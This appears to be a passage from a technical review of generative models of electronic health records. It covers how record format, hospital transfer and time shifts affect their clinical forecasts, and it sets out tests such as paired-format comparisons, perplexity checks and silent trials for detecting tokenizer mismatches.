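The evidence that text length matters is stronger. Hegselmann and colleagues varied the maximum length of the list for the same Stanford patients. Two older embedding models did best with 1,024 to 2,048 tokens and got substantially worse at 8,192, although the longer text contained more of the record. Qwen3-Embedding-8B did best at 4,096 and had no such drop. A hospital that sends a longer history than the developers tested could therefore make some models' forecasts worse.

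### Forecasting from clinical notes

Clinical notes have no template. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained a model to forecast from the notes of 702 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database. They split each admission's notes at a random time before discharge. A second language model wrote questions from the earlier notes, such as whether the patient would need dialysis, and answered them from the later ones. This produced 6,900 questions, of which the researchers kept 500 for testing.

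The open model gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI, was fine-tuned by training a small set of added weights. Each prompt held at most 16,000 tokens, with the oldest notes cut first. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies.

| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, untuned | 0.699 | 0.199 | 0.127 |
| gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned | 0.799 | 0.145 | 0.040 |
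| GPT-5, untuned | 0.795 | 0.146 | 0.042 |
| The same 24.8% risk for everyone | – | 0.200 | – |

The untuned gpt-oss-120b ranked cases moderately well, but its risk estimates were so poorly calibrated that its Brier score was no better than if it had given every case the same risk. Fine-tuning corrected most of the miscalibration. GPT-5 did almost as well without fine-tuning, so a stronger model may not need it for this task. The 500 test questions come from only about 50 admissions, which is too few to tell whether GPT-5 or the fine-tuned model is better.

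Turtel and colleagues write that their model is robust to differences in documentation style, but they do not report testing this, and the training and test notes come from the same hospital. Doctors elsewhere may use other abbreviations, copy more text from earlier notes or record a plan before they act on it. Rewriting the test notes in another hospital's style, without changing the facts, would show how much the forecasts depend on documentation style.

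## Use in another hospital, country or year

When a hospital adopts a model trained elsewhere, the patients, their care and the format of their records all change at once.

### Separating format from patients

Let S(P, f) be a trained model's score on patients P when f writes their records. If the model moves from hospital A to hospital B, its score falls by

S(A, f_A) − S(B, f_B) = [S(A, f_A) − S(B, f_A)] + [S(B, f_A) − S(B, f_B)].

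Obtaining S(B, f_A) requires rewriting B's records in A's style. Suppose the model scores 0.85 at A, 0.78 at B and 0.82 on B's rewritten records. Patients and care then account for 0.03 of the 0.07 drop, and format accounts for 0.04. Rewriting can't restore information that B never recorded, so the share attributed to patients and care may still include some of the format effect.

*PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design, because it kept the same patients and changed only the names of events. The model, also called PORTER, has no fixed input vocabulary. A text encoder, a language model that turns text into a list of numbers, processes the name of each event, and a separate part of the network adds any test value. The researchers trained PORTER on 2.1 million patients of a children's hospital in Toronto, using event names from OMOP, a common schema for health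 records. They then wrote the same patients' records with the hospital's own names. The OMOP version had 19,686 different event descriptions, the hospital's version had 523,724, and only two appeared in both.

The researchers kept the network frozen and trained new classifiers for 74 outcomes on each version. The table shows average AUROC with three text encoders and with a variant that gives each name a random list of numbers.

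| Encoder | OMOP names, as in training | Hospital's own names |
|---|---|---|
| BioLORD (medical) | 0.884 | 0.848 |
| Qwen3 | 0.881 | 0.840 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.881 | 0.818 |
| Random numbers | 0.879 | 0.780 |

With the best encoder, the new names lowered the AUROC by 0.036. A conventional model trained directly on the hospital's names reached 0.873, and Guo and colleagues calculate that PORTER recovered 97.1% of that score. Counting from 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing, is fairer and gives 93%.

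When the names changed, the random variant still scored 0.780, even though nearly all of its inputs for event names were numbers it had never received in training. This kind of test therefore does not heavily penalize unfamiliar inputs. Test values and timing were unchanged, and the refitted classifiers could probably adapt to some of the unfamiliar inputs, which a zero-shot forecast can't do. PORTER's output layer also had a fixed vocabulary during training, so flexible input alone would not let it simulate records in another hospital's codes.

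### FlatASCEND in 208 hospitals

Sainsbury and colleagues applied the version of FlatASCEND trained on the Boston records in MIMIC-IV, without any local training, to eICU, a database of about 200,000 intensive care stays in 208 American hospitals. They kept the weights, the 220-token vocabulary and the boundaries of the laboratory bins from MIMIC-IV. Only 0.7% of eICU tokens were missing from that vocabulary.

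They used two measures. Jaccard similarity is the overlap between the event types in generated records (G) and real ones (R):

J = |G ∩ R| / |G ∪ R|.

It is 1 if the same types appear in both and 0 if they have none in common. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts each token of a real record from the real tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σⱼ log P(wⱼ | w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 6 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

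| | MIMIC-IV | eICU, no local training | eICU, after local training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.954 | 0.682 | 0.820 |
| Perplexity | 6.30 | 776 | 27.4 |

A model that gave all 220 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of 220. FlatASCEND did worse, with a perplexity of 776, so it must have given extremely low probabilities to many events that occurred.

Sainsbury and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the different mix of events in eICU and MIMIC-IV. Diagnoses make up 18.1% of the tokens in eICU but only 1.5% in MIMIC-IV, and medications make up 12.7% in eICU but 4.8% in MIMIC-IV. Patients in one database are unlikely to have 12 times as many illnesses as patients in the other, so much of the difference in diagnoses probably comes from how the databases record them.

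However, the extra diagnoses probably do not fully explain the perplexity of 776. If the model had predicted all other eICU tokens as well as it predicted MIMIC-IV tokens, it would have had to give the diagnoses a typical probability of about 1 in 2 trillion to reach that perplexity. More likely, it predicted many other events badly too.

The patients also differed. In eICU, 5.3% of stays ended in death, compared with 2.6% of hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV. Nobody converted the eICU records to MIMIC-IV's format, so the experiment shows only the combined effect of differences in format, patients and care. Neither measure shows how accurately FlatASCEND would forecast an outcome such as death. A model with very high perplexity could still rank patients by risk reasonably well.

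The researchers then trained the model on eICU records for another 5,000 steps, which took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Diagnoses rose from almost none of the generated tokens to 16.8%, against 20.1% in the real data. (The paper gives the real share as 18.1% elsewhere, perhaps for a different subset.)

The training took only thirty minutes but used a lot of data. If each step used 32 patients, as in the original training, 5,000 steps covered 160,000 stays, or about one pass through the eICU training set. A small hospital could not supply that many. The researchers didn't train a new model on eICU alone, so it is unclear how much the adapted model gained from starting with MIMIC-IV. Local training teaches a model about both the format and the patients, so the recovery doesn't show which of them caused the failure.

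### Transfers with smaller losses

Several other models lost less performance when used elsewhere. In *FoMoH*, Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) took a model trained on Stanford's records and tested it on 14 tasks at Columbia University's medical center in New York. The model uses Mamba, the network design that did best in *Context Clues*. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* compares model transfers among the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine in the Chicago area, and the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV.

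| Model | Move | Trained locally | AUROC after the move | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-2M | UK Biobank to Denmark | nothing | 0.67 | 0.69 on UK Biobank participants |
| Mamba | Stanford to Columbia | outcome classifiers | 0.70 | 0.76 for the same design trained at Columbia |
| PORTER | Toronto to Boston | outcome classifiers | 0.823 | 0.848 for a conventional model trained in Boston |
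| Federated study's models | between three health systems | outcome classifiers, apparently | 0.785 | 0.810 when trained and tested at one site |

The losses range from 0.02 to 0.06, but they measure different things. Only Delphi-2M made its predictions without any local training.

Shmatko and colleagues kept only the first occurrence of each diagnosis in the Danish records and cut every code to three characters. They converted codes from before 1995 from ICD-8, an older edition of the catalogue, to ICD-10. They also removed codes that UK Biobank lacked and chose people aged 50 to 80 to match its age range. In the notation above, this is close to S(B, f_A), because they had rewritten the new site's records in the old site's style. The loss of 0.02 was therefore measured after most of the format had been matched, so it is weak evidence of what would happen with unconverted Danish records.

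Unlike the British records, the Danish records had no data on smoking, alcohol or body mass index, and their diagnoses came only from hospitals. Even so, Delphi-2M mostly predicted the same diseases well in both countries, with a correlation of 0.76 between its British and Danish AUROCs. Its simple format probably helped, because a diagnosis and an age are easier to convert between countries than a laboratory result that depends on a unit and a bin.

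The move from Stanford to Columbia included much less conversion. Pang and colleagues found that the Stanford tokenizer failed to recognise some of Columbia's clinical events, and that the two vocabularies overlapped poorly. The loss varied with the task:

| Outcome at Columbia | Trained at Columbia | Trained at Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.883 | 0.852 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.752 | 0.717 |
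| Heart attack | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| Chronic lymphocytic leukemia | 0.687 | 0.524 |

The leukemia forecasts were close to guessing, possibly because forecasting a rare disease depends on a few specific codes, while many different events can indicate that a patient is seriously ill. The leukemia scores are the least certain in the table, with standard errors of about 0.03.

Pang and colleagues suggest that differences in patients also contributed, and their data show how hard these causes are to separate. Patients in a public sample of Stanford's records averaged 1,718 laboratory tests a year, compared with 817 at Columbia. Stanford's doctors may have ordered more tests, which is a difference in care, or its database may have recorded tests more completely, which is a difference in format.

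The researchers had planned to test a second Stanford model, MOTOR, but couldn't because its published files did not contain enough information about laboratory units. Leaving MOTOR out was safer than running it with the wrong units.

Transferring PORTER from Toronto to Boston gives a rough idea of how much a missing vocabulary matters when local classifiers are available. A conventional model from the same Toronto hospital dropped 69% of the Boston events because it had no tokens for them, much as in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, and scored 0.810. PORTER dropped none and scored 0.823. The variant with random numbers also dropped none but scored 0.812, so keeping the events helped little unless the encoder captured something of their meaning. PORTER still scored 0.025 below the model trained in Boston, perhaps partly because it was trained on children's records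 and the Boston patients were adults.

DT-Transformer is a different case because Zhu and colleagues used only Delphi-2M's design and trained all the weights from scratch. Their results show that the method works on hospital data, but provide no evidence on whether a model trained in Britain would work on that data.

### Training across several hospitals

The federated study nearly removes the difference in format. Experts had already converted the three health systems' records to the CLIF schema. The researchers then built one vocabulary of 1,344 tokens and one set of laboratory bins from the Boston data and used them for all three systems. Across 122,251 hospitalizations and 12 outcomes, moving a model to another system lowered its average AUROC by 0.025.

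Much of this loss probably comes from differences in patients and care, although a common schema can't remove every difference in how hospitals document them. Comparing the 0.025 with the 0.036 that PORTER lost from new names alone doesn't show that format matters more, because the two studies used different patients, outcomes and models, and changing nearly every event name is an extreme change of format.

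LightGBM, a conventional method based on decision trees, lost 0.079 in the same transfers. This comparison may favour the event models, because the study's description suggests that the researchers trained those models' final classifiers on local patients but applied LightGBM unchanged from the other site.

Hospitals can also train one model together without sharing patient records. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the weights to a central server. The server averages them,

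w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ,

where hospital k has nₖ of the n training examples, and sends the result back for another round. Five to ten rounds were enough. Across the three sites, average AUROC rose from 0.767 after one round to 0.779 after five and 0.781 after ten, and stayed at 0.781 after 50.

This method came within 0.011 to 0.024 of a model trained on all the data pooled together. But even pooling helped only modestly, giving an average AUROC of 0.816 with the longest training, compared with 0.810 for models trained at a single site. A shared model was most useful to hospitals with little data, and local models matched it after about 3,000 training examples.

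Instead of averaging weights, a hospital can continue training a model from elsewhere. According to the federated study, Guo, Fries and colleagues moved a Stanford model to Boston and Toronto in 2024, and further training on local data quickly matched the best local performance. Further training can also teach a model a new format, but this works only if the hospital then writes its prompts exactly as it wrote the records for that training.

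### Why a random split of patients doesn't test the future

A model's setting also changes over time within the same hospital, partly because the format of the records changes. American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in 2015, so researchers who combine both periods have to translate the older codes. If an old code has several possible translations, Pang and colleagues choose the most frequent one, and they drop codes that aren't in the official conversion table. Two identical patients could therefore have different tokens because one was diagnosed in 2014 and the other in 2016. Models that keep only the first three characters of a code, such as Delphi-2M and DT-Transformer, avoid some later changes to ICD-10. For example, they shorten both the old and new ICD-10 codes for stage 3 kidney disease to N18.

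New treatments change patients' care, which can make a model's forecasts wrong even when every token is correct. A drug approved after a model's training data end has no recorded results for the model to learn from. If the drug halves hospital admissions for a disease, the model's forecasts of those admissions will be too high.

Comet's developers tested it on randomly chosen patients whom they had left out of training. This shows that the model didn't simply memorise its training patients, but both groups attended the same health systems in the same years. For example, the kidney disease codes introduced in October 2020 had four and a half years to appear in the training records, so a code of this kind in a test patient's prompt was probably in the training data too. In live use, every forecast covers a period after the training data end, and some codes and treatments will be new.

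A temporal split directly tests how well a model works in a later year. Developers train the model on records up to a certain date and test it on what happened afterwards. Zhu and colleagues gave DT-Transformer records up to the end of 2022, skipped 2023, and predicted first diagnoses in 2024.

| Test of DT-Transformer | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Patients left out at random, 1 year ahead | 0.767 |
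| Patients left out at random, 2 years ahead | 0.733 |
| Diagnoses in 2024, 1 to 2 years ahead | 0.713 |

The score was 0.02 to 0.05 lower in the later period, even though the model had trained on the earlier records of most of these patients. The tests also differ in other ways, including how the researchers selected diseases and the moment of prediction, so time may not explain the whole drop. For 80% of diseases, the model still beat a baseline that used only age and sex. For death it did slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.693 against the baseline's 0.716. Predicted yearly rates broadly matched the observed ones.

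Delphi-2M was trained on UK Biobank records up to the middle of 2020 and scored 0.69 on diagnoses from July 2021 to July 2022. Shmatko and colleagues found no substantial shift in diagnostic patterns. PORTER's training data ended in 2024, and it scored 0.884 on admissions after March 2025. These results suggest that a model can remain useful for a year or two, but neither study reports a matching test on an earlier period that would isolate the effect of time.

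Work before 2025 found similar results for ranking. Guo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models pretrained on health records continue to perform well as data change over time. In the 2021 Michigan infection study, the change of year worsened the Brier score but hardly affected AUROC, so predicted risks can become less accurate while the model still ranks patients about as well.

Models trained on MIMIC-IV are harder to test on later records. To protect privacy, the database shifts each patient's dates and gives the true period only as a three-year range. The federated study split its two Chicago-area datasets by date but had to split the Boston data from MIMIC-IV at random.

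### Calendar tokens

Some models receive the date as a token, so a new year can be an unfamiliar input. CEHR-GPT, one of the models tested in *FoMoH*, begins each record with a token for its starting year. Columbia's data end in 2023, so the model has no trained token for a record that begins in 2026.

Comet's five-year bins make the problem less obvious. Its header token for 55–59 years after 1970 covers records that begin from 2025 to 2029, so the token remains valid for years. But the training data end in April 2025, so the token appeared in training only with records that began that year and covered at most four months.

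Every patient who has joined since January 2025 has this token in the header. To make a two-year forecast for such a patient, the model must continue the record far beyond the end of any training record with that header. It might have learned from those short records that such patients' histories soon end, or it might largely ignore the token and rely on diagnoses and drugs. The effect should be weaker for established patients, whose headers contain well-trained tokens, although their time tokens can also add up to dates after the training data end.

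A hospital could write the 50–54 token for new patients instead. The model would have seen this header in training, but the header would place the start of the record before 2025 and could lead the model to predict the care of earlier years. Developers could test which choice does less harm by training a model on records up to 2020, when the 50–54 token was equally new, and comparing both headers on patients who joined later that year.

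## Tests that reveal a mismatch before and after deployment

A good score on historical records is weak evidence that a hospital's live prompts are correct, because developers usually encode those records with the training tokenizer. To find a mismatch, a hospital has to examine the live prompts or compare forecasts for the same patients in different formats.

### Five criteria for simulated risks

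Suhana Bedi, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah of Stanford proposed five criteria for evaluating generative models of health records in a *Nature Medicine* commentary, which they summarise in Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026). They argue that these models are simulators and don't predict outcomes in the traditional sense. The share of simulations that contain a readmission may differ from the real frequency of readmission. A doctor who treats that share as a validated risk could overtreat some patients and miss others.

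A simulated frequency would be the correct risk if the model had learned the true probability of every next event, but next-token training doesn't check whether the frequency is right for any particular outcome. By contrast, an ordinary logistic regression trained on readmissions has an average predicted risk equal to the readmission rate in its training data. The two can differ at a hospital with different patients or records, so both kinds of model need local checks. Nagarathnam and colleagues write that their retrospective results do not by themselves establish that Curiosity-0826-4B's estimates are calibrated risks for individuals.

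The criteria are general, and the last two columns of the table apply them to format faults described in earlier sections.

| Criterion | What it requires | A fault it could catch | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance by event frequency | separate results for rare and common events | lost codes on which one rare disease depends | a wrong age, which affects most outcomes |
| Calibration | predicted risks that match observed frequencies | an extra time token that raises everyone's risk | errors that raise some risks and lower others |
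| Timeline completion | the share of simulations that finish | missing visit-end tokens | a laboratory result one bin too high |
| Shortcut audit | a check for reliance on administrative codes | codes that arrive only after discharge | wrong units |
| Out-of-distribution validation | tests on very different patients without retraining | large differences in codes | live-feed faults, if the test uses historical records |

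A fault that affects only one rare disease may barely change the average result. If a mapping error lowers the AUROC for one of 50 outcomes from 0.80 to 0.55, the average falls by only 0.005. Measuring each outcome separately requires enough cases, but a random sample of 5,000 patients contains only about 50 with an outcome that affects 1% of patients. Nagarathnam and colleagues therefore include at least 500 patients with each outcome where they can, and reweight the results. In a sample of 5,000, each of those 500 patients would have a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 4,500 a weight of 1.1, which restores the 1% rate.

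Completion rates matter because many evaluations leave unfinished simulations out of the score. Placidi and colleagues, for example, disregard any simulation that reaches the step limit without a valid end. If a faulty prompt caused a third of the simulations to fail, AUROC might hardly change, but the completion rate would fall sharply.

To audit a shortcut, developers can remove the suspect codes from the prompts and run the model again. Repeated diagnoses are a shortcut of a different kind. Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, an earlier model from the New York group behind RAVEN, measure it with an "on-time rate":

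r = patients flagged at or before their first recorded diagnosis / all patients correctly flagged.

Suppose a model correctly flags 80 patients with dementia, but 60 of them only after the diagnosis is in the record. Its on-time rate is 20/80, or 25%. Reducing the weight of repeated codes in training raised the on-time rate but lowered overall precision and recall. A score that mixes new and repeated diagnoses can therefore be higher for a model that mostly copies the patient's history. Such a model's predictions would probably also degrade most on a feed that lists each diagnosis only once.

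Out-of-distribution validation changes both the patients and the records, and none of the five criteria requires developers to keep the patients fixed and change only the record format.

### The same patients in two formats

A paired-format test measures Δ, the change in a patient's forecast caused by format alone. It has six steps:

1. Choose several hundred or more patients whose outcomes are already known, with both long and short records.
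2. Write each record with the training tokenizer, then write it again with one change, such as missing time tokens.
3. Convert both versions back into readable events and confirm that nothing else changed.
4. Run the same model on both versions, with the same number of simulations, token limit and retry rule.
5. Run the unchanged version a second time with new random draws.
6. Compare individual risks, calibration, decisions at a threshold and completion rates.

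The repeat run in step 5 is necessary because simulated risks vary by chance. With n simulations and a risk of p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

When a 20% risk is estimated from 60 simulations, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 7 points. A patient's estimate could therefore move from 20% to 30% by chance, even if the format made no difference. Reliably detecting a 5-point change in one patient (with 80% power) would take about 1,000 simulations per format.

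The mean difference over 1,000 such patients is much more precise, with a standard error of about 0.2 points. A test with 60 simulations per patient can therefore measure a fault's average effect well, but it can't identify which patients the fault affected.

The comparison can still show how much the effect varies between patients. Suppose estimates from the two formats differ with a standard deviation of 9 points, while those from two runs of the unchanged format differ with a standard deviation of 7. Variances add, so the standard deviation of the format's real effect is about √(81 − 49), or 5.7 points. The average difference could be zero if the fault raised some patients' estimated risks and lowered others'.

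Decisions at a threshold need the same comparison. Suppose a hospital offers a follow-up call to patients whose estimated risk is at least 20%. For a patient whose risk according to the model is exactly 20%, two runs of 60 simulations lead to different decisions about half the time. At 15%, they disagree about 30% of the time. If a new format changes the decision for 18% of patients, that figure should be compared with the percentage of decisions that change between two runs in the original format.

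REACH, the estimator that blocks the outcome during simulation, can reduce this noise. Solo and colleagues prove that with n simulations, it lowers the variance by s/n. Here s, or spontaneity, is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the rest of a simulated future is fixed. At a 20% risk, each ordinary simulation contributes a variance of 0.16. If s were 0.12, the standard error with 60 simulations would fall from about 5 percentage points to 2.6. SCOPE has no such guarantee. For common outcomes, it can be noisier than ordinary counting, and its estimates can exceed 100%.

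Paired tests can require a lot of computing. When Solo and colleagues reproduced an existing forecasting pipeline, generating the simulations took more than 1,500 hours on A100 graphics processors. A quicker first step is to compare the next-token probabilities immediately after each version of the prompt, which takes one pass through the network and no random draws. A large difference is a warning, but a small one doesn't rule out larger differences later in the simulation.

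### When ranking survives and calibration doesn't

Suppose a faulty pipeline ends every prompt with a "3–6 months" token, which in training always came before another event. Forecasts of an emergency visit within 30 days could then rise for every patient. The table shows invented results for 1,000 patients, assuming correct prompts give perfectly calibrated risks.

| Patients | Patients with a visit | Risk with correct prompt | Risk with faulty prompt |
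|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 | 5% | 15% |
| 300 | 45 | 15% | 35% |
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 70% |

The three groups stay in the same order, so AUROC is 0.73 with either prompt. But the average predicted risk rises from the correct 11.5% to 26.5%. At a threshold of 20%, the hospital would contact 400 patients instead of 100, and the share of contacted patients who have a visit would fall from 40% to 21%. The Brier score worsens from 0.091 to 0.118, which is worse than the 0.102 from giving every patient the average risk of 11.5%.

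Calibration can fail this badly in real models. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter language model that answers yes-or-no questions about a patient with a probability, in one pass without simulation. For death in hospital, it reached an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.902 for a conventional model trained on local outcomes (a difference that could be due to chance). The average predicted risk was 31.2%, but only 2.6% of the patients died. Lee and colleagues attribute the error to the model's lack of information about local death rates, but they didn't test whether record format contributed.

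They corrected the risks with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to local outcomes:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b.

Here p is the original risk and p′ is the corrected risk. As long as a is positive, patients stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. The average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 0.286 to 0.007.

With only 50 labelled patients, the gap was about 0.03. This is a large improvement, but predicting zero risk for everyone would do about as well, with a gap of 0.026, because only 2.6% of patients died. A random sample of 50 would contain only one or two deaths, which is little information for fitting two numbers. With 200 labelled patients, the gap ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the study's yes-or-no outcomes.

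Local recalibration can also hide a format fault. It works well if the fault shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount. But suppose a missing unit raises the predicted risk to 30% for some patients whose true risk is 10%, while other patients are correctly predicted at 30%. Recalibration gives both groups the same corrected risk, which is wrong for both. If someone later restores the missing unit, the old correction will make forecasts too low until the hospital refits it.

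Simulation noise also distorts calibration curves. Suppose a perfect model is run on patients who all have a 20% risk. With 60 simulations per patient, about 95% of the estimates fall between 10% and 30%. Patients with estimates near 30% still have the outcome only 20% of the time, so the model appears to exaggerate high risks. A paired test should therefore use the same number of simulations for both formats and compare the two curves.

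### Checking the prompt before the forecast

Developers can check prompts as soon as a live feed exists, without waiting for outcomes. There is little published evidence on how well such checks detect faults in clinical prompts, so much of what follows is inferred from the tokenizers' rules.

The most direct check is replay, which means sending known records through the live pipeline and comparing its tokens with the correct ones. If the developers have already tokenized those records, software can compare them automatically and report the first position where the tokens differ. A new hospital has no correct tokens, so someone has to prepare a reference set by hand. Fifty carefully chosen records might be enough to find many systematic faults if they include metric units, overlapping visits, pending tests, histories longer than the context window, and patients who haven't visited for a year.

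If the tokenizer orders some events randomly, as Comet's does for diagnoses with the same date, the comparison should ignore the order of those events. Replaying records from a completed database misses mismatches caused by late-arriving data, because the records already include results and diagnoses that a live system wouldn't yet have.

A similar test checks the software that runs the model. Lee and colleagues ran a sample of cases through both their local software and their server, and the two produced identical probabilities for every case. For a simulation model, comparing next-token probabilities is better, because two correct runs can generate different futures.

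A grammar check is a program that tests whether each prompt follows the tokenizer's rules. For Comet, every decile must follow a laboratory test, and every end token must match an open visit. For Curiosity-0826-4B, an end-of-sequence token may appear only after a recorded death. The same program can check simulations, where it would have detected that visit-end tokens were missing after Epic's developers extended the context window.

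Such a program can't detect when a valid sequence describes the wrong patient, as when age and starting year are swapped. It would also usually miss a lost visit-end token in a Comet prompt, since the visit may still be open. Flagging office visits that stay open for more than a day would help, but that requires a medical rule rather than a format rule.

**Unknown tokens.** *EHR-MPC* (2026), which presents a generative model of sepsis patients, reports tokenization statistics for 36,930 patients, with a breakdown for eight hospitals. The median share of unknown tokens per patient was 0.01%, or about two in a typical record of 20,232 tokens. If one hospital had a rate of 3%, the first thing to check would be its code maps.

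A low rate of unknown tokens can be misleading. If the pipeline drops unmapped events instead of writing an unknown token for each one, the rate stays at zero however many events are missing. Comparing the number of events in the source database with the number in the prompt would reveal the loss.

**Token frequencies.** If a laboratory that supplies 5% of a hospital's creatinine results started sending them in µmol/L without a unit, the share of creatinine results in Comet's top bin would rise from 10% to about 14.5%. With 10,000 results a month, the standard error of that share is 0.3 points, so the change would be obvious. With 200 results, it is 2.1 points, and the change could easily be due to chance. A program that checked ten bins for each of 1,000 tests at the 5% significance level would raise about 500 false alarms each time it ran.

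Comet uses the same ten decile tokens for every test, so the program has to count each test together with its decile. Swapping age and starting year leaves Comet's total token counts unchanged, so the program must count tokens by position to detect the swap. None of these counts would detect refitted bins, as the kidney clinic example showed.

Frequencies also change for medical reasons. Ötles and colleagues compared their infection model's 8,070 inputs between two years, using data from the same research warehouse. They sampled one day from each hospital stay so that long stays wouldn't count repeatedly, and they corrected for the number of comparisons. Even so, 116 inputs differed significantly, most of them related to medications and hospital locations. The second year fell in the COVID-19 pandemic, so many of these differences may have reflected real changes in care. A sudden jump on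 the day of a software update suggests a format fault, whereas a gradual change is more likely to come from the patients or their treatment.

### When an improbable prompt is a warning, and when it isn't

Perplexity, which is calculated from the model's predicted probabilities, provides another check. In the 208-hospital test, FlatASCEND's perplexity rose enormously even though its vocabulary covered nearly all the tokens, so perplexity can detect a large change that the unknown-token rate misses. The test couldn't show how much of the rise came from differences in format and how much from differences in patients.

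Paired records remove that ambiguity. *DeVisE* (2025) measures how the perplexity of a patient's admission note changes when the researchers alter a detail about the patient:

ΔPPL = average of (perplexity of altered note − perplexity of original note).

A format test would use the same formula and the same patient, changing only how the record is written. It requires no outcomes or simulations.

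However, low perplexity doesn't guarantee a correct prompt. Suppose a record has 80 event tokens with an average loss of 1.0 and 20 time tokens with an average loss of 2.0. The overall average is 1.2, which gives a perplexity of 3.3. If a pipeline deletes the time tokens, the events may become slightly harder to predict, with an average loss of 1.1. But the perplexity falls to 3.0 because the hardest tokens to predict are gone, so the damaged record looks more normal than the correct one.

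Averaging also hides small faults in long records. If two wrong tokens each add 5 to the loss in a 1,000-token prompt, the average rises by only 0.01 and the perplexity goes from 3.32 to 3.35. Checking the loss for each token would make these two stand out, but it would probably still miss a swapped age in the header, because the model has almost no earlier information there and both ages are common.

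Outside medicine, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) found a similar problem when it tested whether the perplexity of a model's output could reveal unfamiliar inputs. For both summarisation and translation, perplexity scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped heavily. The summarisation model even had lower perplexity on one unfamiliar collection of news articles than on articles of the kind it was trained on. A simulation model could likewise continue a faulty prompt with a confident, ordinary-looking future.

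*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) offers an explanation and a partial remedy. In generative models of genetic sequences, the researchers found that general background statistics can distort the probability of a whole sequence. A health record with hundreds of routine, repetitive tests could similarly have low perplexity even if its units were wrong. Their solution is to subtract the score of a second model that captures only the background:

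score = log P(x) − log P_background(x).

On image datasets, this method detected unfamiliar inputs much better than the raw probability did. For health records, the background model could be one that learns only which token usually follows which, but it would need testing to see whether it helps detect format faults.

Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, argue that developers lack guidance on choosing an out-of-distribution detector. They propose tests for choosing the best one for a particular medical dataset and illustrate them on health records. For format faults, a suitable test would be to damage correct prompts on purpose and count how many the detector catches at an acceptable false-alarm rate. At a hospital that runs 5,000 forecasts a day, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 50 false alarms daily, so a detector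 that catches only extreme cases might be more useful than a sensitive one.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model makes forecasts from live data but clinicians don't see them. In the Michigan infection study, for example, Ötles and colleagues stored a risk score for every eligible patient each day, and only the research team could access them. Because nobody acted on the forecasts, they could not change the outcomes they were meant to predict.

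The trial revealed practical problems that a test on historical data would have missed. The live pipeline failed to run on 10 of 356 days, mainly because of a problem with the feed of admissions and transfers. The researchers also had to select patients from the hospital's live census, because the codes they had used to identify inpatients can change during a stay. At a cut-off set on earlier data, 2.6% of flagged patients developed the infection, compared with 3.6% in the previous year's warehouse data. This comparison can't separate the effect of the new feed from that of the new year, but it describes what staff acting on the alerts would have experienced.

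Comparing inputs can reveal a mismatch sooner than comparing outcomes, which accumulate slowly. After almost a year at a hospital with more than 1,000 beds, the Michigan researchers still couldn't confirm that the live feed had lowered AUROC. If a hospital saves every live prompt and rebuilds it from the completed record 30 days later, the differences show which data were missing, late or revised. Swapping one group of inputs at a time, as the researchers did, then shows which differences affect the forecasts.

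For a model that forecasts two years ahead, a hospital could first check its predictions of earlier outcomes, such as readmission within 30 days or the next laboratory result. A wrong age or a missing time token affects short forecasts too, though some faults mostly affect long ones. After the trial, the hospital can keep monitoring the average predicted risk, the unknown-token rate, prompt length, the completion rate and, once outcomes are known, calibration.

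### Changing the tokenizer and the model together

In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, each of the eight tokenization schemes has its own vocabulary, so the same token number can stand for different events in two models, even when both were trained on the same hospital's data. Epic changed several tokenizer rules between Comet and Curiosity-0826-4B, so a hospital that updated the model but kept the old tokenizer would create several mismatches at once.

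In a safe release, the weights, vocabulary, bin boundaries, code maps, ordering rules, simulation settings and any local recalibration share a single version. Lee and colleagues identify part of their software by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. A forecasting system could compare such fingerprints each time it starts and stop if one doesn't match. This would catch refitted bins immediately, but not a change in a laboratory's units, which would alter the hospital's source data and leave the tokenizer files the same. The hospital would therefore have to repeat the replay test after changes to its own systems as well as after updates to the model.

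In guidance finalised in December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration described "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it intends to make to an AI-enabled device and how it will test them. Such a plan could include a new model and tokenizer. A hospital's change to its laboratory codes is harder to include, because the manufacturer may not know about it.

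### What published studies leave out

A 2026 scoping review in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, led by Guo, covers 53 studies of foundation models pretrained on structured health records. Only 26% of the studies tested transfer to an external dataset, and none described clinical deployment. Many left out basic details about model scale and training compute. The reviewers conclude that reporting is fragmented and that the field lacks established best practices.

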